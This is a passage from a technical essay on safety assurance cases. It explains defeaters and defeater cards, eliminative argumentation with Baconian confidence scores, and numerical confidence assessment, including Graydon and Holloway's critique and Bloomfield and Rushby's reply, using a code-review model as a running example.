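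Rushby thinks the best protection against confirmation bias is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. Engineers disagree about whether outside reviewers should see the doubts that developers have recorded. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Seeing these doubts saves reviewers from repeating work but may steer them towards the developers' way of thinking. The software can hide or reveal defeaters, so reviewers could list their own doubts before seeing the developers' list. Researchers have also begun to use language models to propose defeaters.

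### Doubts dismissed without a recorded reason

Recording a doubt helps later readers only if they can also find out what happened to it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out their reasons. This matters most when somebody dismisses a doubt, because reviewers can't check an unrecorded reason. The researchers used the papers and their own experience to draw up 16 criteria for good documentation, and designed a standard card to meet them.

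The card has a block of basic details, six questions and space for comments. The right-hand column below shows an invented card for a doubt that the company looked into and dismissed.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the code-review case |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | CR-04; test realism; undercutting; version 1; 3 March; dismissed |
| What? | Affected part of the case, description, source | The step from 980 to the top claim; real errors may be harder to find; raised by a reviewer |
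| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or impact | Testers copied the planted errors from old fault reports; staff write only Python; high impact if wrong |
| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | No tools; two senior programmers |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the life cycle | Staff start using another language; could happen at any time; operation |
| Where? | Component, operating context | The model; routine review of company code |
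| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Check languages in use each quarter; records are complete; old reports omit faults nobody noticed; some unusual errors remain untested |
| Additional comments | Notes | One reviewer wanted a larger sample of old faults |

The dismissal was reasonable on 3 March, but it stops being reasonable when staff start writing in another language. Somebody who reads the card can see that. If the only record were the word "dismissed", a new engineer would have to repeat the investigation or trust the old decision.

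Gohar and colleagues also provide a card about a drone's system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. The original argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can make related errors that the combination amplifies. The card exposes this assumption, but its proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun, which doesn't address two of the causes it lists, partial obstruction and radar clutter. The format makes this mismatch easy to see, but somebody still has to compare the entries.

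The researchers have not yet tested the cards in a user study, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill a case with minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. Even a large set of fully completed cards could therefore give a false impression of a thorough search.

### Knowing when to stop

Engineers must eventually stop looking for doubts and make a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for both writing and assessing a case. They call a case indefeasible when people have considered the doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible one remains that could change the decision. Engineers may still accept residual doubts, provided they do so consciously.

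Rushby takes the idea of indefeasibility from philosophers who study the difference between knowledge and a lucky guess. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a woman sees a clock that reads two and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because learning that the clock had stopped would take away her reason for it. A belief is indefeasible if no new fact would take away the reason for it.

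Rushby admits that, in the abstract, nobody can know that a case has reached this state, since a decisive doubt may be one that no one has thought of. He sets a more realistic standard, which is that people cannot imagine any new information that would make them withdraw their belief in the case. People can meet this standard, but whether they do depends partly on their imagination. For example, someone who had never heard of clocks stopping would find no fault with the woman's belief.

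Rushby also argues that engineers can often reduce the problem. If an argument covers a system component by component, they can list every component and check the list against the design. There is no definitive list of hazards, so Rushby moves the doubt to a side-claim that the list is complete. Engineers support that claim with evidence about how they searched for hazards, including how well the search method has worked before. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument over hazards really means that the people making it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

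It would also be impractical to pursue every imaginable objection. Rushby separates "graduated" weaknesses, which engineers can reduce by doing more of the same work, from "noetic" ones, which undermine the whole basis of the evidence. Engineers have to manage graduated weaknesses and eliminate noetic ones. For example, a test that covers only 1,000 errors has a graduated weakness, and engineers can decide how many trials are enough. If the company tested a different version of the model, the weakness is noetic, and no number of extra trials would fix it.

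Critics also worry that reviewers could delay a decision indefinitely by raising trivial doubts. Rushby replies that in an indefeasible case engineers can dismiss such doubts quickly, because they have already recorded the answers. This is plausible for a mature case but helps less during development, when nobody yet knows whether a doubt is trivial. A more practical sign that the search for doubts is nearly complete might be that new reviewers raise only doubts already in the record, although reviewers with similar training could all miss the same thing.

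Rushby's defence is strongest for systems like conventional airliners, where engineers can list the possibilities in advance and know from long experience which methods work. He acknowledges that machine learning weakens both, because engineers cannot easily see how the software works and may not know everything it will encounter. He suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running, so engineers may answer some doubts only after people have started to depend on it.

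## How eliminative argumentation builds confidence

Unlike in Assurance 2.0, where engineers write an argument for safety and attach doubts to it, engineers using eliminative argumentation start by listing the reasons why a claim might be false. Their confidence in the claim grows with each reason they rule out. A successful test adds to that confidence only if it rules out one of the listed reasons.

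Eliminative argumentation goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen extended this reasoning, called eliminative induction, in books published between 1970 and 1989, and gave it a numerical notation. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied it to assurance cases to explain how confident a reader should be in a claim and why. In their account, argument and evidence justify a claim, but people are justified in believing it only to the extent that they have looked for defeaters (reasons for doubt) and eliminated them. They published a fuller description of the method in 2015. BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction in the 2018 certification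 of its operating system.

### The parts of an eliminative argument

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) uses a diagram called a confidence map, which contains claims, evidence, defeaters and inference rules. An inference rule is a general statement that connects premises to a conclusion, such as "if X is a bird, X can fly". It serves the same purpose as a side-claim, but engineers expect it to have exceptions, which they record as undercutting defeaters.

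Writing down the rule behind an inference can be enough to expose a gap. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the example of static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it. An engineer finds no errors this way and concludes that the system is reliable. This inference relies on the rule that a system is reliable if static analysis finds no errors in it. Once stated, the rule is clearly too strong, because static analysis can't find timing errors, mistakes in the requirements or a confusing user interface. The conclusion can therefore be doubtful even when the evidence is good.

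Engineers mark the end of every branch with a terminator. In the 2013 maps this is a shaded circle, meaning that no further doubt seems credible. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses four terminators. The examples below apply them to the code-review case.

| Mark | What the author asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OK | This item is acceptable and needs no further doubt. | Company records show which version of the model staff use. |
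| Res (residual) | This doubt remains, and the authors accept it. | Some very unusual errors may escape the model. |
| UNA (unavailable) | The argument calls for this evidence, but nobody has it yet. | Results from the first three months of use |
| UND (undeveloped) | Nobody has worked out this branch. | "The scoring is right" |

Three of these marks show a reader directly where support is missing. An unsupported premise is more likely to go unnoticed under "OK", since an author can use that mark for anything that seems obvious. It is also easy to confuse residual doubts, which people have considered and accepted, with undeveloped ones, which nobody has examined. In one of their examples, Diemert and colleagues describe the same doubt as undeveloped in one place and residual in another.

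### A worked example: the keypad

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the method with a medical device on which staff enter settings by hand. The top claim of the example is that the design has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three rebutting defeaters challenge it:

- Someone may press two keys at once.
- Different users may read the markings differently.
- One press may register twice.

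The inference rule is that if the designers have dealt with all the identified design errors, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. An undercutting defeater is that they may not have identified every relevant error.

The authors then develop the doubt about markings. To remove it, engineers have to establish that the markings are unambiguous. Two things would count against that claim: an expert review of the design might find ambiguities, or users might make errors because they misread a key. The engineers have a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The original assurance case, drawn in GSN, ended with these two items of evidence. In the confidence map, each item attracts further doubts:

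| Doubt at the end of a branch | What it challenges | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old design. | The review results | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient. | The rule that a clean review means clear markings | Eliminated, because the review followed accepted practice |
| The logs are inaccurate. | The logs | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | The rule that no logged errors means clear markings | Eliminated |
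| The users were not typical. | The same rule about logged errors | Open |
| The conditions of use were not typical. | The same rule about logged errors | Open |

Four of the six doubts have been eliminated, so confidence in the claim about markings is written as 4|6. The count includes only the doubts at the ends of branches because these have replaced the more general ones above them. The map also shows the engineers that their next step is to run trials with typical users in typical conditions. The original diagram would have shown them only that the logs contained no errors.

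### Why 4|6 does not mean two-thirds

Cohen called a score of this kind a Baconian probability. If people have identified n doubts about a claim and eliminated i of them, the score is i|n, read as "i out of n". A score of 0|n means only that nobody has eliminated any doubts yet, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means that the claim is certainly false. A score of n|n means that no identified doubt remains. Goodenough and colleagues wrote the score as i/n in 2012 and as i|n a year later, noting that it is not a fraction. Reducing 2|4 to 1|2, for example, would change the number of remaining doubts from two to one.

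A change in wording can alter the score. Suppose the company with the code-review model has listed five doubts and eliminated four. The remaining doubt is that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so the score is 4|5. A colleague then splits this doubt into three, that real errors may involve two files, may be subtler, or may occur in kinds of code the testers never used. The score is now 4|7. Read as a fraction, it has fallen from 80% to about 57%, although the company has learned nothing new about the model. If the colleague had instead split one of the eliminated doubts into three, all already answered, the score would have risen to 6|7, or about 86%.

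Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in a program made of four blocks of instructions. They were looking for errors so gross that any run through the faulty block would reveal them. A single successful test passes through three of the blocks, so if the argument goes block by block, the test eliminates three of four doubts and gives 3|4. If the argument goes path by path, the same test gives 1|2, because the program has only two paths. They advise against comparing scores from differently structured arguments and recommend looking at the number of doubts still open. That works for the program, where one doubt is left either way, but not for the code-review model, where the number of open doubts went from one to three. A reader there has to look at what the doubts are.

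Goodenough and colleagues also compare the Baconian score with an ordinary probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing a gross error, the program has about a 99.6% chance of being free of them before anyone tests it, and the test raises this to 99.9%. That improvement looks negligible, but the Baconian score rises from 0|4 to 3|4, which they find more informative about what the test achieved. Someone deciding whether to use the program would probably want the 99.9%, provided there is good evidence for the one in a thousand. The Baconian score is more useful for deciding what to test next, because it shows that one block has never run.

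That count covers only doubts about the blocks. The paper then adds one doubt about the inference rule, which it eliminates with a proof, and three about the test record, which it leaves open, so the score becomes 4|8. When several claims support a higher one, the higher claim's score includes all their doubts and any of its own, counting shared doubts once.

### Weights, missing doubts and proof

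An obvious objection is that the count gives every defeater the same weight, however serious it is. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues conceded that some defeaters are more likely than others and said the numbers should reflect likelihood or importance, but they left this to later work. By 2015, Goodenough was treating elimination as a matter of degree, with contrary evidence able to lower the probability that a defeater had been eliminated, which brought back the ordinary probabilities that the count had avoided.

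The count also doesn't reflect extra evidence. If 15,000 successful tests eliminate a doubt, another 15,000 don't change the score. Goodenough and colleagues say they care mainly about the remaining doubts, because people can read them and decide which deserve more work. This is a good reason to keep the list of doubts, but it does little to justify the score.

The list of doubts may also be incomplete. A team that thinks of only one doubt and removes it scores 1|1, which counts as total confidence under this method, while a more careful team might find 20 doubts, remove 18 and score 18|20. The keypad example has the same weakness. If nobody had thought of user errors, there would have been no reason to examine the logs, and the claim about markings would have scored 2|2 instead of 4|6.

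Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts is not enough to prevent confirmation bias. Listing them changes the question from whether the sub-claims fully support the top claim to whether anyone has overlooked a doubt, and that question needs an argument too. Engineers can answer it with evidence about how people searched for doubts, as they can for a list of hazards. Some doubt will remain, and Diemert and colleagues want stakeholders to hear about it. This reply seems right, but it depends on engineers including in the diagram the doubt that the list is complete. If they do, an honest team can rarely claim n|n for anything complicated.

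Bloomfield and colleagues describe the goal of an eliminative argument as refuting "the system is unsafe". In classical logic, this is the same as establishing that the system is safe. But engineers who have refuted ten ways for a system to be unsafe still need the premise that there are no others before they can conclude that it is safe.

Goodenough and colleagues regard assurance arguments as always open to revision and do not claim to offer proof. When no identified doubt remains, they say only that people have no reason to doubt the claim. The weight of that conclusion depends on how hard people looked for reasons to doubt the claim. Years of hostile review by people who know the system would give it considerable weight, and an afternoon's discussion almost none, but both could produce the same score.

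### Comparison with a positive argument

In Assurance 2.0, an author can write an eliminative argument by pointing an exact defeater at a claim and then trying to refute the defeater. If the claim is that a new light is OK, the defeater is "the light is faulty". To refute it, the electrician has to rule out a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring. In a positive argument, the electrician would have to show that all three parts are OK, so most of the inspection work is the same.

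Both arguments also need the premise that nothing else can fail. In the positive argument it is a side-claim that needs support, and in a confidence map it is an undercutting defeater that needs an answer. The published rules of Assurance 2.0 do not use this premise in the eliminative version. Refuting all three alternatives leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, even if the electrician has also shown that no other fault is possible. Read literally, the rules therefore leave "the light is OK" unsupported as well, a problem the positive argument does not have.

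A positive argument makes it easier to see how a system achieves safety. Bloomfield and colleagues favour positive arguments and treat defeaters as temporary, so the finished case can read as an explanation of why the system works. But a claim with supporting evidence looks settled until somebody thinks to challenge it.

An eliminative argument places each piece of evidence under the doubt it is meant to remove, which makes it easier to see why the evidence is there. Open doubts also stay in the written argument, next to the evidence they affect. But it is awkward to explain a complicated design as a list of things that haven't gone wrong. The original method did not let authors support a claim with sub-claims. Diemert and colleagues dropped this restriction because they found it useful in practice to break a complex claim into simpler ones. This change brings their version closer to a positive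 argument.

The two methods also treat unfinished work differently. In a confidence map, the claim about keypad markings is rated 4|6 because two of its six doubts are still open. In Assurance 2.0, the same claim would be unsupported until engineers had either refuted those two doubts or accepted them as residual. This stricter rule is probably better for deciding whether to release a device. During development, almost every claim would be unsupported under that rule, so the list of open doubts is more helpful, and engineers can get it from either method.

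### Planning for evidence that does not exist yet

Some of the evidence in an assurance case arrives late, especially evidence from the system's use. Diemert and colleagues propose a pattern called incremental assurance for showing in the diagram what an argument has now and what would strengthen it. Engineers start with a doubt and place beneath it the evidence they have and the evidence they expect, marking anything missing "UNA". They then write one or more inference rules to say how confident each combination of evidence would make them that the doubt is resolved. They choose from four levels (unknown, low, moderate and high) and explain the choice.

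The smallest example concerns a routine that sorts data, and the doubt is that the routine contains a defect. Engineers have acceptable records of code inspection and unit tests, but no formal proof. Under one rule, inspection and tests together give moderate confidence, because neither can show that no defects exist. Under another, adding a proof would give high confidence. Confidence is therefore moderate, and readers can see how to raise it. But a proof would bring its own doubts. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) treats proofs like other support and looks for doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference.

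Diemert and colleagues also apply the pattern to part of a safety case for a Canadian air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. One claim in the safety case is that the system detects duplicate codes quickly enough. Software tests, simulations and past field data support this claim.

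One doubt is that the simulations did not cover a wide enough range of conditions. The engineers based the simulation scripts on real operations, which under their rules gives low confidence that this doubt is resolved. An analysis showing that the scripts covered the known hazardous scenarios would raise it to high, but that analysis is missing (marked "UNA"). The low confidence passes up through the higher-level rules, so the engineers cannot say with high confidence that they have dealt with duplicate codes on arriving aircraft. Because they wrote the rules down, they can trace this weakness to the missing analysis. Producing it would not be enough by itself, because a claim about resolving duplicates is also undeveloped.

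The levels are still matters of judgement. Diemert and colleagues ask authors to decide how much residual doubt a rule can tolerate, and they describe combining different degrees of confidence as continuing research. New evidence may also weaken the argument. If a system occasionally fails at low temperatures, Goodenough and colleagues see only two choices, either repairing it or narrowing the claim to temperatures above freezing. Goodenough's later slides add that engineers may be able to show that the reported failure was not a failure, or they can reopen an eliminated doubt and accept lower confidence. For the code-review model, the company might collect three months of results and find that the model misses far more real errors than planted ones. It would then have to reopen the doubt about realistic errors, even if it had marked that doubt as eliminated before staff began using the model.

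## How confidence assessment locates weak premises

A list of open doubts doesn't show the company which doubt matters most. Confidence assessment is a way to find out by attaching numbers to the premises. The numbers are degrees of belief, so 0.95 means that an informed person thinks a premise is 95% likely to be true.

Confidence assessment requires two separate estimates. The first is how strongly a piece of evidence supports the leaf claim above it. The second is how doubtful the top claim is when it depends on many slightly doubtful premises all being true.

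### How much a piece of evidence adds

Write P(C) for the probability that someone gives to a claim C before seeing the evidence E, and P(C | E) for the probability they give it afterwards. It is tempting to treat P(C | E) as the strength of the evidence. In their earlier report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be high only because P(C) was high to begin with. They prefer confirmation measures, which compare the two. Two simple ones are:

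- Keynes's measure (1921): log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells's measure (1982): P(C | E) − P(C)

Both are zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim.

In the code-review case, one claim is that the scoring credited only correct reports. The programmer who wrote the scoring program is already 94% sure of this. The company produces a signed form stating that the testers followed the scoring procedure, and the programmer's confidence rises to 95%. An outside auditor starts at 50%, rescores a sample of the model's reports by hand, finds no mistakes and also ends at 95%.

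| Evidence | Before | After | Keynes (natural log) | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scoring again by hand | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The form added almost no support, and the programmer's 95% depends on an earlier belief that has no evidence in the case. If the company recorded only the final figures, the two pieces of evidence would look equally good.

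Both measures have a drawback, which is that they depend on where a person starts. The programmer can gain at most six percentage points, however good the evidence. A third measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking, avoids this:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. From the figures above, the auditor's result is 19 times as likely if the scoring was right, while the form is only about 1.2 times as likely. These ratios stay the same whatever the reader believed beforehand, so Good's measure seems the most useful of the three for finding weak evidence. It also makes people consider whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. If testers always sign the form, a signed form is weak evidence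 that the scoring was right.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use Keynes's measure to explain when further evidence is worth collecting. If E₁ is the evidence a person already has and E₂ is new, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is large only if E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but much more likely if the claim is also true. Someone who has seen the model find 980 of 1,000 planted errors will expect a similar score on another 1,000 of the same kind. The ratio is then close to 1, so the second test adds very little support for the claim.

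Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers apply the ideas informally at this stage, without numbers. But once engineers accept that the evidence is strong enough, they need an estimate of P(C | E) to carry upward through the argument.

### How doubt accumulates when every premise has to be true

Suppose the company gathers evidence on the seven premises from its code-review diagram and reaches 95% confidence in each. Suppose also that the top claim follows if all seven are true. Let cᵢ be the confidence in premise i and dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ be the doubt.

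The premises fail to establish the top claim only if at least one of them is false. As with residual doubts, the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, so:

P(all premises true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ) = c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)

This bound, called the sum-of-doubts bound, is zero if the right-hand side is negative. It holds even if the premises are not independent, because adding the doubts counts any overlap between them more than once, which can only make the result too cautious.

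The product rule starts from the fact that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, this becomes P(A) × P(B). For n independent premises:

P(all premises true) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

There is also a ceiling. All the premises together can't be more probable than the least probable one, so P(all premises true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ). This ceiling and the sum-of-doubts bound are together known as the Fréchet bounds. For the seven premises:

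| Calculation | Result | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound: 1 − 7 × 0.05 | 0.65 | No two premises are ever false together. |
| Product: 0.95⁷ | 0.70 | The premises are independent. |
| Upper bound: smallest of the seven | 0.95 | All seven are false in the same circumstances. |

Someone who is 95% sure of each of the seven premises may therefore have to accept a 35% chance that at least one is false. To guarantee 95% confidence that all seven are true, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each. With 20 premises at 95%, the lower bound on confidence that all are true falls to zero.

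The lower bound also applies to the top claim, which is true whenever all the premises are. But staff might be able to rely on the model even if a premise is false, so the upper bound limits only the confidence that this argument can provide, not overall confidence in the top claim.

The true figure could well lie above the product. If the testers knew little about the company's work, they may have both planted unrealistic errors and given the model unrealistic files, so two premises would fail for the same reason. In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby expected good estimates to lie between the sum-of-doubts figure and the product, a range that excludes this possibility. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because they found that the top-level figure always came out very low and reflected little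 of how the argument worked.

### When one line of support can back up another

If either of two lines of support would be enough to establish a claim, confidence in the claim can be higher than either line provides alone. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in it, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim lacks support only when both fail, so engineers multiply the doubts (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), and confidence rises to 99.5%. If static analysis succeeds only where testing does, confidence stays at 95%.

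The company could face the same problem if it compared planted errors with old fault reports and also ran the model on the reported faults. Both checks would omit faults that nobody had noticed, so the second might add much less than it seemed to.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by their confidence in a side-claim that the two methods are independent and adequate. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, and they conclude that the second method adds little. But testing alone gave 95%, so on this calculation the extra evidence lowers confidence in the claim. The multiplication assumes that the claim has no support if the side-claim is false. If only independence fails, testing still supports the claim at 95%, and the total confidence is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

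The choice of formula can matter more than the numbers that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven formulas to the same three confidence figures, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Relationship between the three claims | Result |
|---|---|
| All necessary, with no assumption about dependence (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent (product) | 0.612 |
| All necessary, each depending on the ones before it | 0.761 |
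| Each covers a separate, equally weighted set of circumstances (average) | 0.85 |
| The same, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Alternatives that overlap completely (largest figure) | 0.90 |
| Independent alternatives (product of doubts) | 0.997 |

The third row also uses an assumed confidence of 0.89 in the second claim if the first is true, and of 0.95 in the last if both the others are true. The averages treat each figure as the confidence within its own set of circumstances. Averaging makes sense when exactly one of those sets of circumstances will arise, for instance when a system will meet only the first hazard, only the second, or both together. It would be wrong for the seven code-review premises, because they all have to be true at once.

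### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian network can represent premises that are only partly dependent on each other. It is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. People supply a probability for each quantity that depends on nothing else. For each of the others, they supply a table of probabilities covering every combination of values of the quantities it depends on, and software calculates the remaining probabilities. The tables grow quickly as dependencies are added. A yes-or-no premise that depends on three other yes-or-no premises needs eight probabilities.

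Bloomfield and Rushby model software testing with a small network, using probabilities they admit are invented. The network includes the oracle, which is whatever decides if each test result is correct. Under their assumptions, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing, so a high probability afterwards is weak evidence that the tests are effective. They instead calculate how often incorrect software would pass, and report 33%. The rate is this high mainly because of the oracle, which the original argument assumed to be correct. If engineers first require a specification that is easy to test against, the rate drops to 13%. Recalculating from their printed tables gives about 14% and 8% instead, but the oracle is still the weak point.

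Dempster–Shafer theory lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose the company has some evidence that staff will keep reading the model's reports. It might assign 0.5 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.4 to "either". Belief in the premise is then 0.5, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. With a single probability, the company would have to divide the 0.4 between true and false.

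This distinction could help find gaps, because a wide difference between belief and plausibility marks a premise that lacks evidence, while low plausibility marks one with evidence against it. But to use the theory, assessors must assign an amount to every combination of possibilities and choose a rule for merging sources. Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives that can give different answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory is a poor fit for the reasoning inside an assurance case, where they prefer to check the logic separately.

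### Changing one premise at a time

Sensitivity analysis uses any of these calculations to find the premise that most limits confidence in the top claim. Engineers raise the confidence in one premise at a time, keep the others fixed, and see how much the result changes. In the table below, the seven premises have different invented figures. Before any increase, the lower bound is 0.27 and the product is 0.44.

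| Premise | Confidence | Lower bound if it were certain | Product if it were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Staff keep reading the reports despite false alarms. | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| The model does as well with the staff's files and instructions. | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Nothing else makes the test misleading. | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
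| The company can tolerate the errors that the model misses. | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| The scoring credited only correct reports. | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Staff use the version that the company tested. | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The premise about real errors limits the top claim most on either calculation. In an argument this simple, anyone could find that premise by sorting the second column. The analysis becomes more useful when some premises back each other up. Suppose the 0.98 for scoring comes from two independent checks, the auditor's sample at 0.95 and a review of the scoring program at 0.60. The review now has the lowest figure in the whole case, but making it certain would raise the product by less than one percentage point, because the auditor's sample already removes most of the doubt about scoring. Making the premise about real errors certain would raise the product by 19 points.

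Engineers can rarely be certain of a premise, so they might do better to ask how far a realistic piece of work could raise their confidence in each one. For example, no study could make the company certain that nothing else is wrong with its test. Changing the confidence figures one at a time can also hide a shared cause. If the testers' ignorance of the company's work affects both the planted errors and the files, one investigation could raise confidence in two premises, and engineers should change both figures together.

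A more serious limitation is that leaving a premise out has the same effect on the score as being certain of it. The sum of residual doubts has the same problem. The company's original one-step case, with 99% confidence in the test record and no other premises, would have scored 0.99. After a reviewer finds the seven missing premises, it scores about 0.44. The argument has improved, since readers can now see what it depends on, but its score has fallen by more than half. Baconian scores have a different limitation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that they leave the size of each gain in confidence undefined.

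### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), from NASA's Langley Research Center. It examines twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of combining evidence, and one uses weighted averages. Most of the papers offered a single worked example with a plausible answer. The only empirical support Graydon and Holloway found was an experiment with 31 students on one method and a survey of 21 safety experts on another.

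They first tried to reproduce each paper's own example. Then they changed some of its details, often to extremes, but kept the original weights and rules where possible so that they couldn't easily be accused of misusing the method. They counted an implausible answer as a counterexample, and found one for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three papers, two had no example they could reproduce, and they judged the third's example unsuitable.

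One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues that is based on Dempster–Shafer theory. An analyst gives each item of evidence three scores that add up to 1: how far it is sufficient, how far it is insufficient and how much is uncertain. When an argument covers several hazards, the method averages their scores. The original example had two hazards, which Graydon and Holloway increased to 21. For each of the first 20, engineers have a formal proof that the design eliminates the hazard, with a sufficiency of 0.800. For the last, a fault tree analysis and test results together give 0.815. The sufficiency of the top claim is:

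(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20. The proof doesn't show what the engineers meant it to show, and its sufficiency drops to 0.050. The top claim becomes:

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Uncertainty about the top claim hardly changes, moving from 0.099 to 0.096. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency, but this argument still passes that test. The 19 sound proofs about other hazards conceal the fact that nobody has shown hazard 20 is under control.

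If the scores were independent probabilities, multiplying them would give about 1% with the good proof and 0.06% with the bad one. An engineer would notice the drop, but the figures would be hard to use because both would make the case look hopeless.

Graydon and Holloway argue that anyone who proposes a method must show that its answers are trustworthy, and that nobody had done so well enough to justify using one to decide whether to deploy a critical system. They do not say that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggest three tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results, acceptable arguments about the same system should score about the same, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

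### The 2025 reply

Bloomfield and Rushby accept many of these criticisms of other methods but say their own 2025 method avoids them. Under that method, engineers choose a formula for each step according to how its premises are related, then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. They do this only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the defeaters. In the counterexample about hazard 20, reviewers would not accept a claim with a score of 0.050 as true, so engineers would never start the calculation.

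Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic does handle another of the counterexamples, in which doubt about an essential premise had too little effect. Graydon and Holloway took a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues and cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the other premises, they get 89.9% confidence in safety when confidence in completeness is 99.9%, and they would get about 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

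Only the check before the calculation catches the problem with hazard 20. Reviewers would surely stop a claim at 5% confidence, but they might not stop one at 60%. The 2025 method may also use an average for separate hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If 20 hazards have 95% confidence and another with the same weight has 60%, the average is 93.3% instead of 95%. Somebody who looked only at the average would miss the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assigning numbers exposes weakly supported claims, which is true if people read the number for each claim.

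Graydon and Holloway also object that scores can depend on how engineers divide up the hazards. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If engineers split the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in the smaller parts would adjust to match. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weights provide a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original claim's weight. But someone has to justify those weights, and the papers Graydon and Holloway examined gave little guidance on choosing them.

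The reply is persuasive about the most extreme counterexamples but doesn't show that the resulting figures are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and worked examples, but don't report any of the three tests that Graydon and Holloway suggested.

### Absolute figures and comparisons

An absolute confidence figure for the top claim is not yet a sound basis for releasing a system. It depends on unverified judgements, on a choice of formula that can move the answer from 0.55 to 0.997, and on whether the argument includes every necessary premise. Low figures are more informative than high ones. If confidence in a necessary premise is only 0.70, the argument can't support more than 0.70 confidence in the top claim, however the other premises are related, and adding a missing premise can't raise that limit.

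Comparing two arguments is also risky, since the one that states more of its premises may score lower for that reason alone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expects comparative judgements to be useful even if nobody can calculate a trustworthy absolute figure. This is most plausible for comparisons within a single argument, where the premises and formulas stay the same and only one confidence figure changes.

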